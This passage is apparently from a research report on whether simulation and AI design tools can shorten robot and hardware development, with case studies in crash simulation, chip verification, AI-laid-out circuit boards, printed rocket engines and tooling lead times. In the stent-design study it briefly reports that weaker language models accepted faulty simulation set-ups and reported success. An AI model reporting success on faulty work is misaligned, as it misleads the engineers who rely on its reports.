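Practitioners' views on simulating contact and deformable objects have changed little. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen, in *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, name these as what simulators still tend to get wrong. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) concludes that a more detailed simulator is rarely enough by itself, because friction, contact and actuator heating leave errors even after calibration. A common remedy is to train a network to predict the remaining error and add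 its output to the simulator's. This can work without a new theory of friction, but it needs recordings from the real robot.

A designer can also avoid what is hard to predict, for example by using bolts instead of an adhesive, or by giving a cable a wider bend to keep it far from its fatigue limit. These choices add weight or take up space, so a robot designed to be predictable will usually be a little worse than the best possible robot, but that may be a good tradeoff for a first product.

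### How large the gap is in a robot joint

In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of modelling a highly geared actuator. They trained the first model on torque measurements from a test stand, taken mostly while the motor turned at a steady speed. On motions not used to fit it, the model's predicted joint position was wrong by 14.20 milliradians on average, or about 0.8 degrees.

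The team then fitted a second kind of model to recordings of the joint moving, without using a torque sensor. They used a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and this shows whether to raise or lower that parameter. The best version cut the error to 7.54 milliradians, which reduces the position error at the end of a 40-centimetre shin from 5.7 to 3.0 millimetres.

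The first model was already calibrated, so the comparison is demanding. That model missed what happens when a joint accelerates sharply or hits something, because steady rotation contains little information about either. In a separate test on a walking robot, Kovalev and colleagues compared their model with default simulator settings. Over 10 runs, the robot whose controller had trained with the new model travelled 46% farther on average and strayed 75% less in rotation. The team tested only actuators with high gear ratios and a built-in position controller.

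The other result concerns whole-body motion, where errors in every joint combine with balance and contact with the ground. *Physical AI* describes ASAP, a method tried on the Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot performs a set of motions, and a network learns to correct each command in the simulator until the simulated body moves as the real one did. The corrected simulator led to more accurate tracking of agile movements than conventional calibration did. According to the survey, however, such a correction may hide a calibration error elsewhere in the system that appears only at speeds, loads or contact points outside the fitted motions.

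These results are encouraging for the development schedule because the recordings are short and engineers can calibrate an actuator on a bench before the rest of the robot exists. But a few seconds of motion contain almost no information about wear. Bjelonic and colleagues list ageing and temperature among the limits of their method, since both shift the parameters after calibration.

### What simulation has done for car makers

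The much longer record for cars begins with engineers finding problems earlier. In *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance*, Thomke and Fujimoto (2000) used the term front-loading for finding and solving problems at earlier stages. They found in a field study that Toyota had done this through a systematic effort. They also describe how Boeing and Chrysler used digital mock-ups to find parts that would collide, a fault that could otherwise stay hidden until the first full assembly or later.

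Checking whether parts collide is an ideal task for a computer because the answer depends only on geometry. For other problems, Thomke and Fujimoto recommended using simulation for fast cycles of trial and correction, and prototypes later on, because they match reality more closely. Toyota's experience is therefore evidence that simulation can help engineers find faults earlier, but it does not show that a car maker can do without physical prototypes.

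A larger study found that better simulation does not necessarily reduce the number of prototypes. Thomke's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports on 72 car projects from the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. Simulation improved greatly over those years, but the number of physical prototypes per project did not fall significantly overall. Western firms had more advanced digital tools than Japanese firms but built at least as many prototypes.

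Stricter safety rules may have increased the need for tests, and the savings may have come just after the sample ended. Managers gave Thomke another explanation, saying that engineers who had learned from physical models for decades did not trust the simulations and so built extra prototypes to check them. He thinks their doubts were justified in some areas, but that the extra prototypes wasted resources in crash safety, where the simulations were good enough.

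Some Japanese firms did better with cruder models. They ran their first crash simulations only months after starting the vehicle's layout, earlier than their Western rivals, and firms that simulated early also had physical prototypes sooner. The early models were probably far from perfect, but building them made the engineers discuss problems while changes were still cheap. In their survey, Marion and Fixson similarly found that digital tools did not necessarily reduce total working time, and often moved the work into different phases. Teams were also tempted to keep revising because changes were easy. A superintelligence would be less likely to distrust a good model out of habit, although the people who approve its designs might still ask for a prototype.

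#### BMW's crash models

BMW went further than the firms in that sample. Dassault Systèmes' *Moving Towards Zero-Prototyping for Automotive Passive Safety* (2020) describes how BMW developed the 6 Series Gran Coupé without crash-safety prototypes. BMW revised the design in simulation and went straight to hardened production tools, rather than first making temporary tools, building trial cars by hand and crashing them, as it normally would. Crash tests on early cars from the production tools closely matched the predictions. This is a clear case of simulation removing a whole stage, although the account covers only crash safety and comes from the company that sells the software.

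BMW and its supplier took almost a decade to develop their crash simulation to this point. Earlier models reproduced how the car crumpled overall but left out how sheet metal tears and spot welds break. In an offset frontal crash, such a model made the wall in front of the passengers about 30% too stiff, so it underestimated how far the wall would be pushed into the cabin. The developers added these failures and compared the results with physical tests, including one that crushed a door pillar until it broke completely.

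To succeed, the team had to overcome all the obstacles in the table. They had to represent how a weld fails, measure the materials, and run models detailed enough to include thousands of small failures. The 30% error is also a warning, because the older model had looked convincing at the scale of the whole car.

The new process left less room for error. SIMULIA's *Predictive Crashworthiness Simulation in a Virtual Design Process without Hardware Testing* explains that BMW's engineers got their first feedback from physical tests only after the production tools existed, when changes were extremely expensive. Until then, they had no test data from the new car to calibrate its simulation models, so they had to rely on what they had learned from previous cars.

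Testing components is a cheaper way to get some physical evidence early. In *A Novel Virtual Development Process for Side Impact at Magna Steyr*, Eichberger, Michbronn and colleagues checked side-impact simulations against component tests, which reduced the need for complete prototype cars. A robot maker could do the same with a knee or a hand.

By 2026, German regulators had accepted some of BMW's simulations as equal to physical approval tests. According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), the company had spent around 20 years refining its simulation methods and validating them against crashes. BMW began developing the approval method in 2024, and inspectors at TÜV SÜD had to audit it before the federal motor authority could accept it.

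BMW Group ran about 90,000 crash simulations for its latest 7 Series. A single simulation can take around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors. If they all took that long, running them one after another would take some 300 years. Running them in parallel lets engineers try far more designs than they could in physical crash tests, which is a large benefit even where the final physical test remains.

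### Why chips still fail the first time

Chip designers rely on simulation even more heavily, because a finished chip is almost impossible to alter. Most chips still need more than one attempt, even though digital logic should be easy to simulate, since its rules are exact and the designers wrote them.

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, carried out with the Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 people, of whom 320 worked on chips built for a fixed purpose or product. Only 5% of this group (about 16 people if everyone answered) reported that their first manufactured version succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most respondents reported several manufacturing rounds before production, even though checking the design took roughly half of project time.

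The long-term decline is harder to measure. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts first-time success at 30% to 33% in the surveys from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26% in 2018. But in 2024 the survey changed how it recruits participants, so Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises against comparing exact values from before and after the change. The 2026 sample also included many people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips.

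Part of the problem is the number of situations to check. A circuit with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states (about 10^30), too many for any team to simulate. Another part is deciding what to simulate. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail when firmware, workload and power use interact in the real product, even though every block passed its checks and the software started correctly on an emulator. Harry Foster, who presents the results in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), cautions that the data do not establish a single cause for the fall.

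Robots have failures of this kind too. When Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal to run, it reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 3 in reality, because the battery could not supply more than 32 amperes. The physics of a current limit is simple, but the simulation didn't include it.

The chip results give strong reason to doubt that accurate equations guarantee a working first version. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because finding a forgotten interaction mostly takes thought. An AI that could examine a whole design at once and imagine every way of using it might prevent many of these failures. The survey's figures do not yet show current AI having that effect. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* finds that 82.8% of participants use AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly into their checking.

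### Faster answers from surrogate models

Machine learning can also replace the slow solver. Engineers train a network, called a surrogate model, on the inputs and results of many past simulations or physical tests until it can estimate the result for a new design. It does not step through the physics, so an answer can take seconds or less.

Crash safety is again an early application. WardsAuto's *BMW Using AI to Plan Crash Test Performance on Drawing Board* reports that BMW's crash engineers began working with the software company Monolith in 2019 to predict the force on a passenger's shin. In July, BMW Group (2026) announced a larger project with the French AI company Mistral, based on more than a petabyte of stored crash simulations. The models are meant to help engineers see where a structure absorbs energy and which results look unusual. The announcement gives no figures for speed or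 accuracy.

A surrogate model that produced a result in one second would be 108,000 times faster than a 30-hour crash simulation. Running 1,000 such simulations to train it would first take 30,000 hours of computing, though a company could run many at once or use results it already had. Training a surrogate is worthwhile when engineers want to compare thousands of similar designs.

Replacing a single 30-hour simulation with a surrogate model shortens development much less than the speed gain suggests. The hardware start-ups interviewed by Looney and colleagues took a median of 19 weeks per prototype, and 30 hours is about 1% of that. Surrogates save more time when each simulation depends on the result of the last. Fifty 30-hour runs in sequence take about nine weeks. A surrogate could cut that search to minutes, leaving one or two full simulations to check the chosen design.

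That check is necessary because a surrogate's predictions are unreliable for designs unlike those it was trained on. Suppose every housing in the training data bends slightly under load. The surrogate may predict slightly more bending for a housing with much thinner walls, when the walls would actually buckle. A surrogate also reproduces the solver's mistakes. If BMW had trained one on its older crash models, it would also have made the cabin wall 30% too stiff, and testing it against more of the same simulations would not have exposed the error.

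### Could physical tests serve only as confirmation?

The best argument for simulation-first development is that a superintelligence could work around the flaws of an imperfect simulator. Companies hold decades of test data, much of it never used to improve a general model. A superintelligence could combine these records, find better equations and learn how uncertain each prediction is. It would choose designs whose behaviour it could predict with confidence, and test components where it could not. Each experiment would then improve the model for all later products instead of correcting one prototype. Tests of the complete robot would only confirm what the engineers already expected.

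BMW's crash work shows that simulation can replace physical prototypes. This was possible because the product was of a familiar kind, its predecessors had been tested for many years, and a crash lasts only a fraction of a second. The data from those tests would help with a robot's frame or its behaviour in a fall, but much less with a new artificial skin or a gearbox that has to survive thousands of hours of use.

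New materials are the hardest case for simulation. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* discusses British research projects on touch sensors, artificial muscles and magnetic replacements for gearboxes. It argues that AI could suggest materials and layouts, but that simulation would be an imperfect substitute for testing a sensor material through a month of intense use. It concludes that very good AI should minimise the number of design cycles without eliminating them. That seems right for parts with no test history. For a conventional motor in a new housing, the evidence from BMW supports a more ambitious view of what simulation can replace.

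Calibration requires real hardware, so the first test of a new joint supplies missing numbers as well as confirming a prediction. But the 20 seconds of motion and day of computing it needs are a small part of any development programme. Building the hardware takes longer, though one actuator on a bench is much quicker to build than a series of complete robots.

Simulation can also save time when its predictions are uncertain. Suppose a team skips an engineering build that would have taken six weeks, about the middle of Lee's range, and orders production tools immediately. If the build would have exposed a fault that requires a new tool, the team loses another 12 weeks, using Instrumental's figure. Leaving aside the redesign, which both plans need, skipping the build saves time on average if the chance of such a fault is below 50%.

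It is hard to be confident that no part of a whole robot will need a new tool. If a robot has 100 newly designed parts, each with an independent 1% chance of needing one, the chance that at least one does is 63%. To bring that chance below 50%, the designer would have to be more than 99.3% sure that each part won't need a new tool. With only 20 new parts, about 96.6% would be enough. A company that wanted to skip a build would therefore gain as much from reusing proven joints and housings as from a much better simulator.

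## What have AI design tools saved in hardware built so far?

AI tools have designed circuit boards and rocket engines in days or minutes, and some of these products worked the first time they were built. Almost all the time saved was design time. Where the makers reported how long manufacturing took, it took longer than the design. None of the tests lasted long enough to show how the products would wear.

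### Circuit boards

A circuit board starts as a schematic, a diagram of which components connect to which. Engineers then lay out the board by placing the components and routing copper tracks between them on several layers. Quilter, a Los Angeles start-up, sells software that automates this step. In 2025 it tried the software on a small Linux computer with two boards and 843 components.

Professional designers had quoted 428 hours for laying out both boards by hand. Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the company's software ran for 27 hours and that engineers then spent 38.5 hours correcting the result, about 9% of the quoted labour. Some corrections were preferences, such as larger copper areas for carrying power. Others were needed because certain signals have to arrive together. Engineers match the lengths of these signals' tracks to ensure this, but the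 software had not accounted for the delay added by the plated holes that join layers.

An outside manufacturer made the boards. The first ones started up, loaded Linux and ran a camera, a display and a network connection at the same time, according to Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025). PCD&F's *Quilter AI Tool Lays Out Complete Computer Design in Less Than Week* reports that such projects typically plan for as many as three to five redesigns. Getting a working board on the first attempt could therefore have saved as much time as the faster layout.

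But this was a fairly easy test of first-time success. Quilter rebuilt an existing computer around a widely used processor, so other engineers had already worked out the circuit. A new circuit can fail for reasons unrelated to its layout. The team could also check its main board with a processor module that was known to work.

Some news coverage exaggerated the saving. TechRadar's *AI designed this Linux computer with 843 parts and dual-PCBs* reports that the team designed and assembled the computer in one week. Nijhawan (2026) explains in All About Circuits that the week ran from the schematic to a layout ready for fabrication. Manufacturing came afterwards, and Quilter's articles on the corrections and the tests leave out how long it took. At 40 hours a week, the manual layout would have taken one designer nearly 11 weeks. If manufacturing took three weeks either way, the total would fall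 from about 14 weeks to four. This would speed up the building of a robot joint only if the board was the last part to arrive.

All the figures for time saved come from Quilter, the company that sells the software. Its *Download Project Speedrun Design Files* provides the starting files, the raw output and the corrected version, so outside engineers can see how much people changed the output. Remaining work includes testing heat, electromagnetic interference, long-term reliability and variation across a larger batch.

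### Rocket and jet engines

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron. Noyron is deterministic, unlike a language model. Its developers have encoded physics, engineering rules and the limits of manufacturing processes in the program, which works out a complete design from the required performance. This takes seconds or minutes, according to a March announcement by Aspire Space (2026), one of LEAP 71's customers.

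The first Noyron engine ran in June 2024. Airborne Engineering's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), an account from the test site, confirms that the engine produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, roughly the weight of half a tonne, in a long burn. It was 3D-printed in copper and took a matter of weeks to go from preliminary design to finished engine.

LEAP 71 stresses that no human designed the engine. Its project partner, the University of Sheffield, says guidance from its team ensured the design worked the first time. Both accounts can be true, because the Sheffield engineers gave their advice while LEAP 71 was developing the program, before the automatic design began. The program can reuse that advice for later engines.

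3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that two later methane engines with four times the thrust went from specification to ignition in under three weeks. One had an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle, and the other was an aerospike, whose exhaust expands along a central spike. *LEAP 71 Tests Two 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines in Weeks* reports that temperatures and pressures stayed within the expected ranges, but that LEAP 71 still planned to use the data to improve how the engines start and shut down. The company said it had fired an engine about every four weeks for 18 months, which would be about 20 firings whose results could help improve later engines.

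If the design takes minutes, printing the engine and preparing and running the test take up almost all of the three weeks. A program that designed engines a thousand times faster would bring the first firing forward by less than an hour.

Manufacturing takes longer for bigger engines. Aspire Space's upper-stage engine, with 200 kilonewtons of thrust, took 289 hours (about 12 days) to print in Shanghai, and the first attempt produced a complete engine. Aspire Space and LEAP 71 announced their agreement in November 2025 and the finished engine about four months later, so printing took up roughly a tenth of that time. They scheduled the first firing for later in 2026, and until it happens the engine is evidence only that the design can be printed, not that it works.

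A first firing is also an early step in developing an engine. The Exploration Company (2026) is developing a 15-kilonewton engine for lunar landers in a programme launched in 2022. In early 2026 it fired the complete system, including its electric pumps, 26 times in seven weeks at the site where LEAP 71 had tested its first engine. That campaign alone lasted more than twice as long as LEAP 71 took to go from a specification to a first firing. The comparison is weak evidence about which design method is better, because the projects had different aims and a lander's engine must restart reliably on the Moon.

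General-purpose chatbots had a harder test in a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2026. MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) reports that teams had four weeks to design a small jet engine and to build and test a reduced version of its combustor, the chamber where the fuel burns. The 31 students had practically unlimited use of leading language models, along with workshops, outside suppliers and professional design software. One of the seven teams withdrew in the first week. By then the other six had initial designs, and two of them eventually tested complete engines.

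One of these two, Fast and Fractured, used AI heavily to compare possible designs. Nobody on the team had worked on gas turbines before, yet its combustor lit on the first attempt. Suppliers then delayed the team week after week. When it ran the whole engine, the rotor rubbed against the stationary housing and seized. The winning team, 811 Crew, had more relevant experience and mostly avoided AI. Its engine started, switched to jet fuel and produced net thrust.

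In MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, Zolti Spakovszky, director of MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concludes that AI can substantially speed up engineering, but that manufacturing "remained the fundamental rate-limiting step". The AI that students used to search for suppliers found companies that were not interested in the project's tight schedule. The suppliers who delivered were ones the team already knew personally.

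The contest does not show whether AI helped or hurt, because the teams also differed in experience. Andreea Bobu, another of the professors, thought the winners' scepticism about AI had slowed them down, and that the fastest team in the early sprint had combined experience with heavy use of AI. The evidence about manufacturing is stronger, because manufacturing delayed even a team that had quickly found a workable design.

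### An automated laboratory

Engineers can also automate making and testing. In *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024) at Boston University looked for hollow plastic shells that protect whatever is behind them by crumpling. They described each shell's shape with 11 numbers and could print it in any of seven plastics, which gave trillions of possible designs.

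They measured how much energy a shell absorbed before the stress on it passed a chosen limit. They then divided this by the most energy that any structure could absorb without passing the limit:

K = (1/σₜ) ∫ σ dε, taken from ε = 0 to εₜ

Here σ is the stress, σₜ is the stress limit, ε is the fraction by which the shell's height has been reduced, and εₜ is the value of ε at which the stress first exceeds the limit. A perfect absorber would stay exactly at the stress limit until it was completely flat, and would score 100%. The team had tried simulation for simpler properties, but could not quickly or accurately predict how a shell would behave once it began to buckle and fold against itself.

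Five 3D printers made the shells. A robot arm carried each one to a scale, a camera and a press that crushed it. Software added the result to a statistical model of all the results so far and chose the next design. The laboratory ran 25,387 experiments, of which 13,250 gave valid data. At the typical rate of about 50 a day, the experiments would have taken about 17 months, or about 28 if that rate excludes the 40% of the time when nothing was running.

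The best single shell scored 75.2%, compared with the previous record of 71.8% for balsa wood and 68.1% for the best synthetic foam. Repeated tests of the record design averaged 73.1%, and another design averaged 73.3% over 15 copies, so the reliable improvement on balsa is about 1.5 percentage points. Earlier printed structures designed for this purpose usually scored below 50%, so the improvement on them is much larger.

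People made some of the most important changes, although individual experiments did not need them. After more than 15,000 experiments, the team noticed that many plastic shells were the wrong height. The shells were being removed while the printer beds were still warm, and the force bent the plastic. Once the team let the beds cool before removing the shells, the best score rose from 60% to 68% in a series of jumps. Later, the team saw that the statistical model kept underestimating the best shells and refitted it to designs close to the record. The score then rose from 70.6% to 75.2%.

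Snapp and colleagues think the resulting data could now support better models than the one they started with. For robot development, the main limit of this approach is that it suits only some kinds of parts. A printer can make a plastic shell without help, and a single crush test is enough to evaluate it. A printer can't make a hardened steel gear unaided, and testing the gear for wear may take weeks. Automation could remove the waiting between such tests, but it would not shorten the tests themselves.

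### What current language models can design

Benchmarks cover more kinds of design than the built examples do, but they score computer files and simulations. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called FunCADBench, in which language models had to design 46 kinds of mechanism, from clamps to alarm clocks, and could choose how each one would work. A design passed if it performed every required function in a physics simulator and passed geometry checks, such as one for colliding parts.

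With three hours for each task, GPT-6 Astra passed 22 of the 46 tasks and Grok 4.6 passed 19. Thirty-four of the tasks were solved by at least one of the four models tested. Fable 5.1 was the strongest model, but it solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks.

The models depended heavily on testing. Astra passed one task when it had only the list of requirements and chose its own checks, eight when it had a simulator, and 22 when the researchers' system tested each function and reported exactly what had gone wrong. A gripper designed by Fable shows why this helped. It passed a short test, but a repeated-use test showed that the object tipped over after the gripper let go, so the next grasp missed. Fable widened the pads and the support and reduced the force applied to the gripper, and the second grasp then held.

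Corrections like this are easy when the simulator is right, but each correction to behaviour that it gets wrong would need another physical part. All four models did worst on tasks that depend on contact, such as catching, releasing and sliding, which simulators also handle poorly. To save computing time, the simulator could represent a pair of gears by the motion they transmit, without calculating how the teeth touch, so the test does not measure wear. Zhang and colleagues printed and assembled a few of the mechanisms, including a two-digit counter, as examples but did not use them for scoring.

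Language models have improved quickly at designing products with several parts. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 106 such designs, including chairs and tables. GPT-4o succeeded overall on 1.89% of them, GPT-5.5 on 34.91% and GPT-6 Astra on 57.55%. Software checked whether the parts were valid solids and connected correctly, and an AI model judged from drawings whether the product would do its job. The gaps between Astra's fitted parts differed from the reference designs by 0.33 millimetres on average. That may not matter in a chair, but it is more than six times the error allowed for each part in the earlier actuator example.

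A study from November comes closer to an engineer's daily work. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra improve a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The model could change about 1,650 values in the design and run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each. It cut the strain in the most heavily loaded bends by 32%, for $19 in model fees. An industrial optimisation program with the same simulation limit cut it by about 10%.

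Astra saved skilled analysis work by reading the detailed results after each round and deciding what to change. A person still had to set up the simulation, because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. Nobody built the stent. Starostina and colleagues checked an earlier Astra design, which had looked 25% better than the original, in a more detailed model that included crimping the stent before it expands. In that model the strain was only 14% lower, so the design was still an improvement, but much of the apparent gain depended on what the first simulation had left out.

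### More work, but how many more products?

Software development gives some idea of what happens when one stage speeds up much more than the others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the highest figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before.

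This suggests that the steps after writing the code limited releases. Someone has to review the code, test it and decide to release it, and those steps may not have sped up as much as the writing. Alternatively, developers might have put more changes into each release or written more code that they never meant to publish.

The study can't show how strong such a limit is for hardware, because nobody has to manufacture a finished program and copying it costs almost nothing. The steps after design probably limit progress on a gearbox more than on an app, but confirming this would require measurements on gearboxes.

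### Machines that have to last

The built examples differ in how much of their timing is public.

| Built design | Design time | Manufacturing | Test result | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilter's computer | 27 hours of software, 38.5 hours of engineers' work | Time not given | Ran Linux and several tasks at once | Worked at the first |
| LEAP 71's two 20-kilonewton engines | Minutes | Under three weeks, including design and preparing the test | Both fired | First firing of each |
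| Fast and Fractured's jet engine | First version in a week | Weeks of supplier delays | Rotor seized | One engine test |
| Boston University's record shell | Automatic, between tests | About 50 shells a day, including tests | 75.2% efficiency | Experiment 21,285 |

The evidence on design time is good enough for a rough estimate. In the practitioners' figures for small products, concept work and detailed engineering take 10 to 22 weeks of the total 32 to 70. If AI cut both stages to 9% of their present length, as Quilter's software did with layout labour, development would be about 9 to 20 weeks shorter, a little under 30% of the total. Applying the result from a single task to two whole stages probably overstates the saving, but the estimate also leaves out any time saved by needing fewer prototypes.

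The first-attempt successes are a reason to expect some saving of that kind. However, a circuit board has no moving parts, and LEAP 71 prints its engines as single pieces. The jet engine, which had a rotor spinning close to a stationary housing, seized. One student engine proves little, but the benchmark results also suggest that AI design tools handle contact between parts poorly, and a robot's joints are full of gears and bearings that touch.

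A humanoid also has many joints that must all work at once. *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* describes research robots with hundreds of moving parts, any one of which can stop the machine. Suppose a robot has 30 joints and each fails at random about once in 15,000 hours. The robot would then break down about every 500 hours.

None of the built examples has required a durability test. Testing whether a computer starts, an engine fires or a shell crumples gives the main result within minutes or hours. A gearbox, though, can run perfectly on its first day and wear out after 2,000 hours. Designing it in an afternoon lets the life test start weeks earlier, but 2,000 hours of continuous running at normal speed still take 12 weeks.

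## How fast can prototype parts and production tooling be made?

A workshop can machine or print most robot parts within days of receiving the drawings. Precision gears take longer, and a part that needs its own mould or die usually takes weeks because someone has to make the tool first. Customers can already pay for much faster delivery, so much of this time must be spent waiting rather than working on the parts. The rest depends on how fast machines can cut, harden and finish metal.

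### Ordinary and express orders

According to Protolabs' *Lead Times*, the contract manufacturer makes a machined part in three days, or on the same day if it has capacity. Anodising, which gives aluminium a hard oxide layer in an acid bath, adds five days. Clear or black anodising adds no days on another of the company's machining services, so the chemical process can't account for most of the five days. Similarly, i.materialise's *How Long Does It Take To Order A High-Quality 3D Print Online?* reports that most orders ship within ten business days, although the printing itself often takes only one or two.

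The difference between ordinary and express service is largest for circuit boards. *PCB Manufacturers Offering the Shortest Turnaround Times* (Freeman, 2024) gives two to eight weeks for standard manufacture and as little as 24 hours for express orders. Express manufacturers keep materials in stock and reserve staff and machines for urgent work. They charge more and mostly accept simple boards. Even express orders take longer for complex boards. WellPCB's *24 Hour PCB Manufacturer* quotes five to ten days for boards with 14 or more layers, because every layer adds imaging and bonding steps.

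Fitting the components takes longer than making the bare board. Sierra Circuits, a Californian manufacturer, offers finished boards in as little as five days. But Bittele Electronics' *Full Turn-Key PCB Manufacturer* warns that if a component sells out between design and order, the customer may wait 15 weeks for the factory to make more. An AI designer could avoid many of these delays by checking stocks continuously and choosing components that have substitutes.

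Fictiv, a company that arranges manufacturing for engineers, offers gears in as little as 12 days if they are cut with a rotating toothed tool, or seven days if they are cut with an electrically charged wire. A batch of 650 gears for HEBI Robotics took six weeks, including heat treatment and assembly.

| Part | Ordinary time | Fastest time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machined housing, uncoated | 3 days | Same day | Protolabs |
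| Bent sheet-metal part | 5 days | 3 days | Protolabs |
| Printed plastic part | Usually within 10 business days | 3 days | i.materialise, Protolabs |
| Bare circuit board | 2–8 weeks | 24 hours | Freeman |
| Precision gears | 6 weeks for 650 | 7–12 days | Fictiv |
| Small moulded part | 7 days | 1 day | Protolabs |
| Small steel mould and first samples | About 24 business days | 12 business days | Fictiv |

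The schedule for a casting depends on the mould. ExOne, a maker of sand printers, printed the moulds for five aluminium transmission housings in about four hours, though a foundry still had to pour and clean the castings. Stamping dies, which press sheet metal into shape, are machined steel tools, like injection moulds. The nearest guide to how long they take is LANPDT's figure of 8 to 16 weeks for tooling in general. Prototypes usually don't need stamping dies, because a workshop can laser-cut and bend the sheet metal.

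Gears have the longest chain of processing steps. For a car gearbox gear, Longsheng Manufacturing, a Chinese supplier, lists two weeks to make a mould for the blank, three days to form the blank, five for rough machining, two for heat treatment and three for finish machining, followed by inspection. A prototype gear cut from solid bar doesn't need the mould or the forming, which leaves ten days plus inspection. Some of those days are probably spent waiting in queues too. The heat treatment is harder to shorten, because carbon has to diffuse into the steel to harden it, and hardening to twice the depth takes roughly four times as long at the same temperature.

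In the earlier actuator example, express orders could cut the wait for the gears from six weeks to under two. The motor would still take four weeks, so the total would fall only from nine weeks to seven.

### One injection mould, step by step

An injection mould has two halves, the core and the cavity, which close around a space in the shape of the part. A press fills the space with molten plastic, which cools and hardens. Fictiv describes a P20 tool steel mould for a plastic part about 96 millimetres long. The customer receives the first samples after 12 business days, about half the time a traditional supplier needs.

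ZetarMold's *Injection Molding Lead Time Breakdown*, from a toolmaker in Shanghai, gives typical ranges for each step.

| Step | Days | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and review | 3–7 | Thinking, and waiting for the customer's answers |
| Buying steel | 3–10 | Stock and transport |
| Machining | 7–15 | Cutting rates and queues |
| Spark erosion of fine details | 3–7 | Slow removal of metal |
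| Polishing and assembly | 3–5 | Skilled handwork |
| Trial shots | 1–3 | Setting up the press |
| Measuring the samples | 1–2 | Inspection |
| Correction, for about 60% of moulds | 3–5 | More machining and a second trial |

Without a correction, the steps take 21 to 49 days in total. ZetarMold quotes only 15 to 25 business days for a simple steel mould, presumably because some steps overlap. The table omits heat treatment because toolmakers usually buy P20 steel already hardened. A mould that takes 15 to 20 days in P20 takes 20 to 25 in H13, a harder steel that has to be hardened in a furnace, so hardening and slower cutting together add about five days.

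Better planning could remove many of the other days. The customer's review of the design should take three days, but can stretch to ten if the engineers discuss changes only at weekly meetings. Fictiv saves two or three days by buying steel blocks that are ready to machine, and five or six by working on different parts of the mould in parallel. Toolmakers can also fit a new core and cavity into a standard outer frame instead of making a new frame.

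These savings leave little machining. Cutting the core and cavity of Fictiv's small mould takes less than a day. Fitting, polishing and assembly take another day, and so do adjustments after the first shots. If spark erosion takes two days, the total is about one working week. That is a rough minimum for a small, simple mould when the steel is in stock, every machine is free and nothing goes wrong.

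Cooling adds little to the length of a mould trial. A trial needs 50 to 200 shots. At 20 seconds each, the upper limit Figure reports for its moulded parts, 200 shots would take just over an hour. ZetarMold says the one to three days a trial takes can't be compressed, but most of that time must go on mounting the mould and finding the right temperature and pressure. Good predictions could shorten the search for those settings.

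Cutting metal also took up little of the time at a Portuguese toolmaker. *Lean Six Sigma Approach to Improve the Production Process* (Pereira, Silva and colleagues, 2019) followed the core of one mould over the 12 weeks from buying the steel to the first trial. Processing took about 164 hours, changeovers 23 and rework 29, and the core sat idle between stages for another 201. Assuming a 100-hour working week, as the paper does, processing took up about 14% of the available time. The four times add up to only a third of the 12 weeks, and the rest probably includes steel delivery and delays within stages.

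The most common causes of stoppages were a missing operator (16.4%), programming the machine (14.4%) and changing tools (12.4%). An AI could write the programs before the steel arrived and schedule the operators better, but a person or robot would still have to change the tools.

MoldMaking Technology's *Lean Manufacturing in the Moldmaking Business* guesses that toolmakers add value during less than 1% of the time the steel is in their shop. The Portuguese measurements suggest this is far too low for the core, which usually gets priority. A more useful example in the article comes from outside toolmaking. A department that repaired electrical transformers cut its average time from 33 days to 22 hours by removing delays.

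For small parts and simple moulds, waiting and avoidable delays probably account for between half and four fifths of the ordinary lead time. Fictiv's 12-day mould supports the lower figure, since it already takes half the traditional time. The one-week minimum and the Portuguese core support the higher figure. Larger and more complicated moulds have more metal to remove and more pieces to fit, so processing probably makes up more of their lead time.

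### Tesla's sand moulds

A change of method has promised to save the most time on large castings. Tesla uses huge presses to cast the front and rear of a car's underbody, each as a single piece, a method known as gigacasting. Reuters' *Gigacasting 2.0* (2023), citing five unnamed people familiar with the work, reported that the company wanted to cast nearly the whole underbody in one piece, replacing about 400 parts.

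Testing the design was difficult because machining a change into a large metal test mould could cost $100,000, and making the mould again could cost $1.5 million. A design might need half a dozen or more changes before it met the requirements for fit, noise and crash safety. Tesla therefore turned to firms that print test moulds from sand. A printer spreads thin layers of sand, gluing each one in the shape of the mould, and can produce a new version within hours.

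| Testing the design of a large casting | Metal prototype mould | Printed sand mould |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6–12 months | 2–3 months |
| Relative cost | 100% | 3% |

The saving is three to ten months. Since printing takes hours, casting, testing and redesign must take up most of the remaining two to three months. A superintelligence could shorten the redesign and might need fewer versions.

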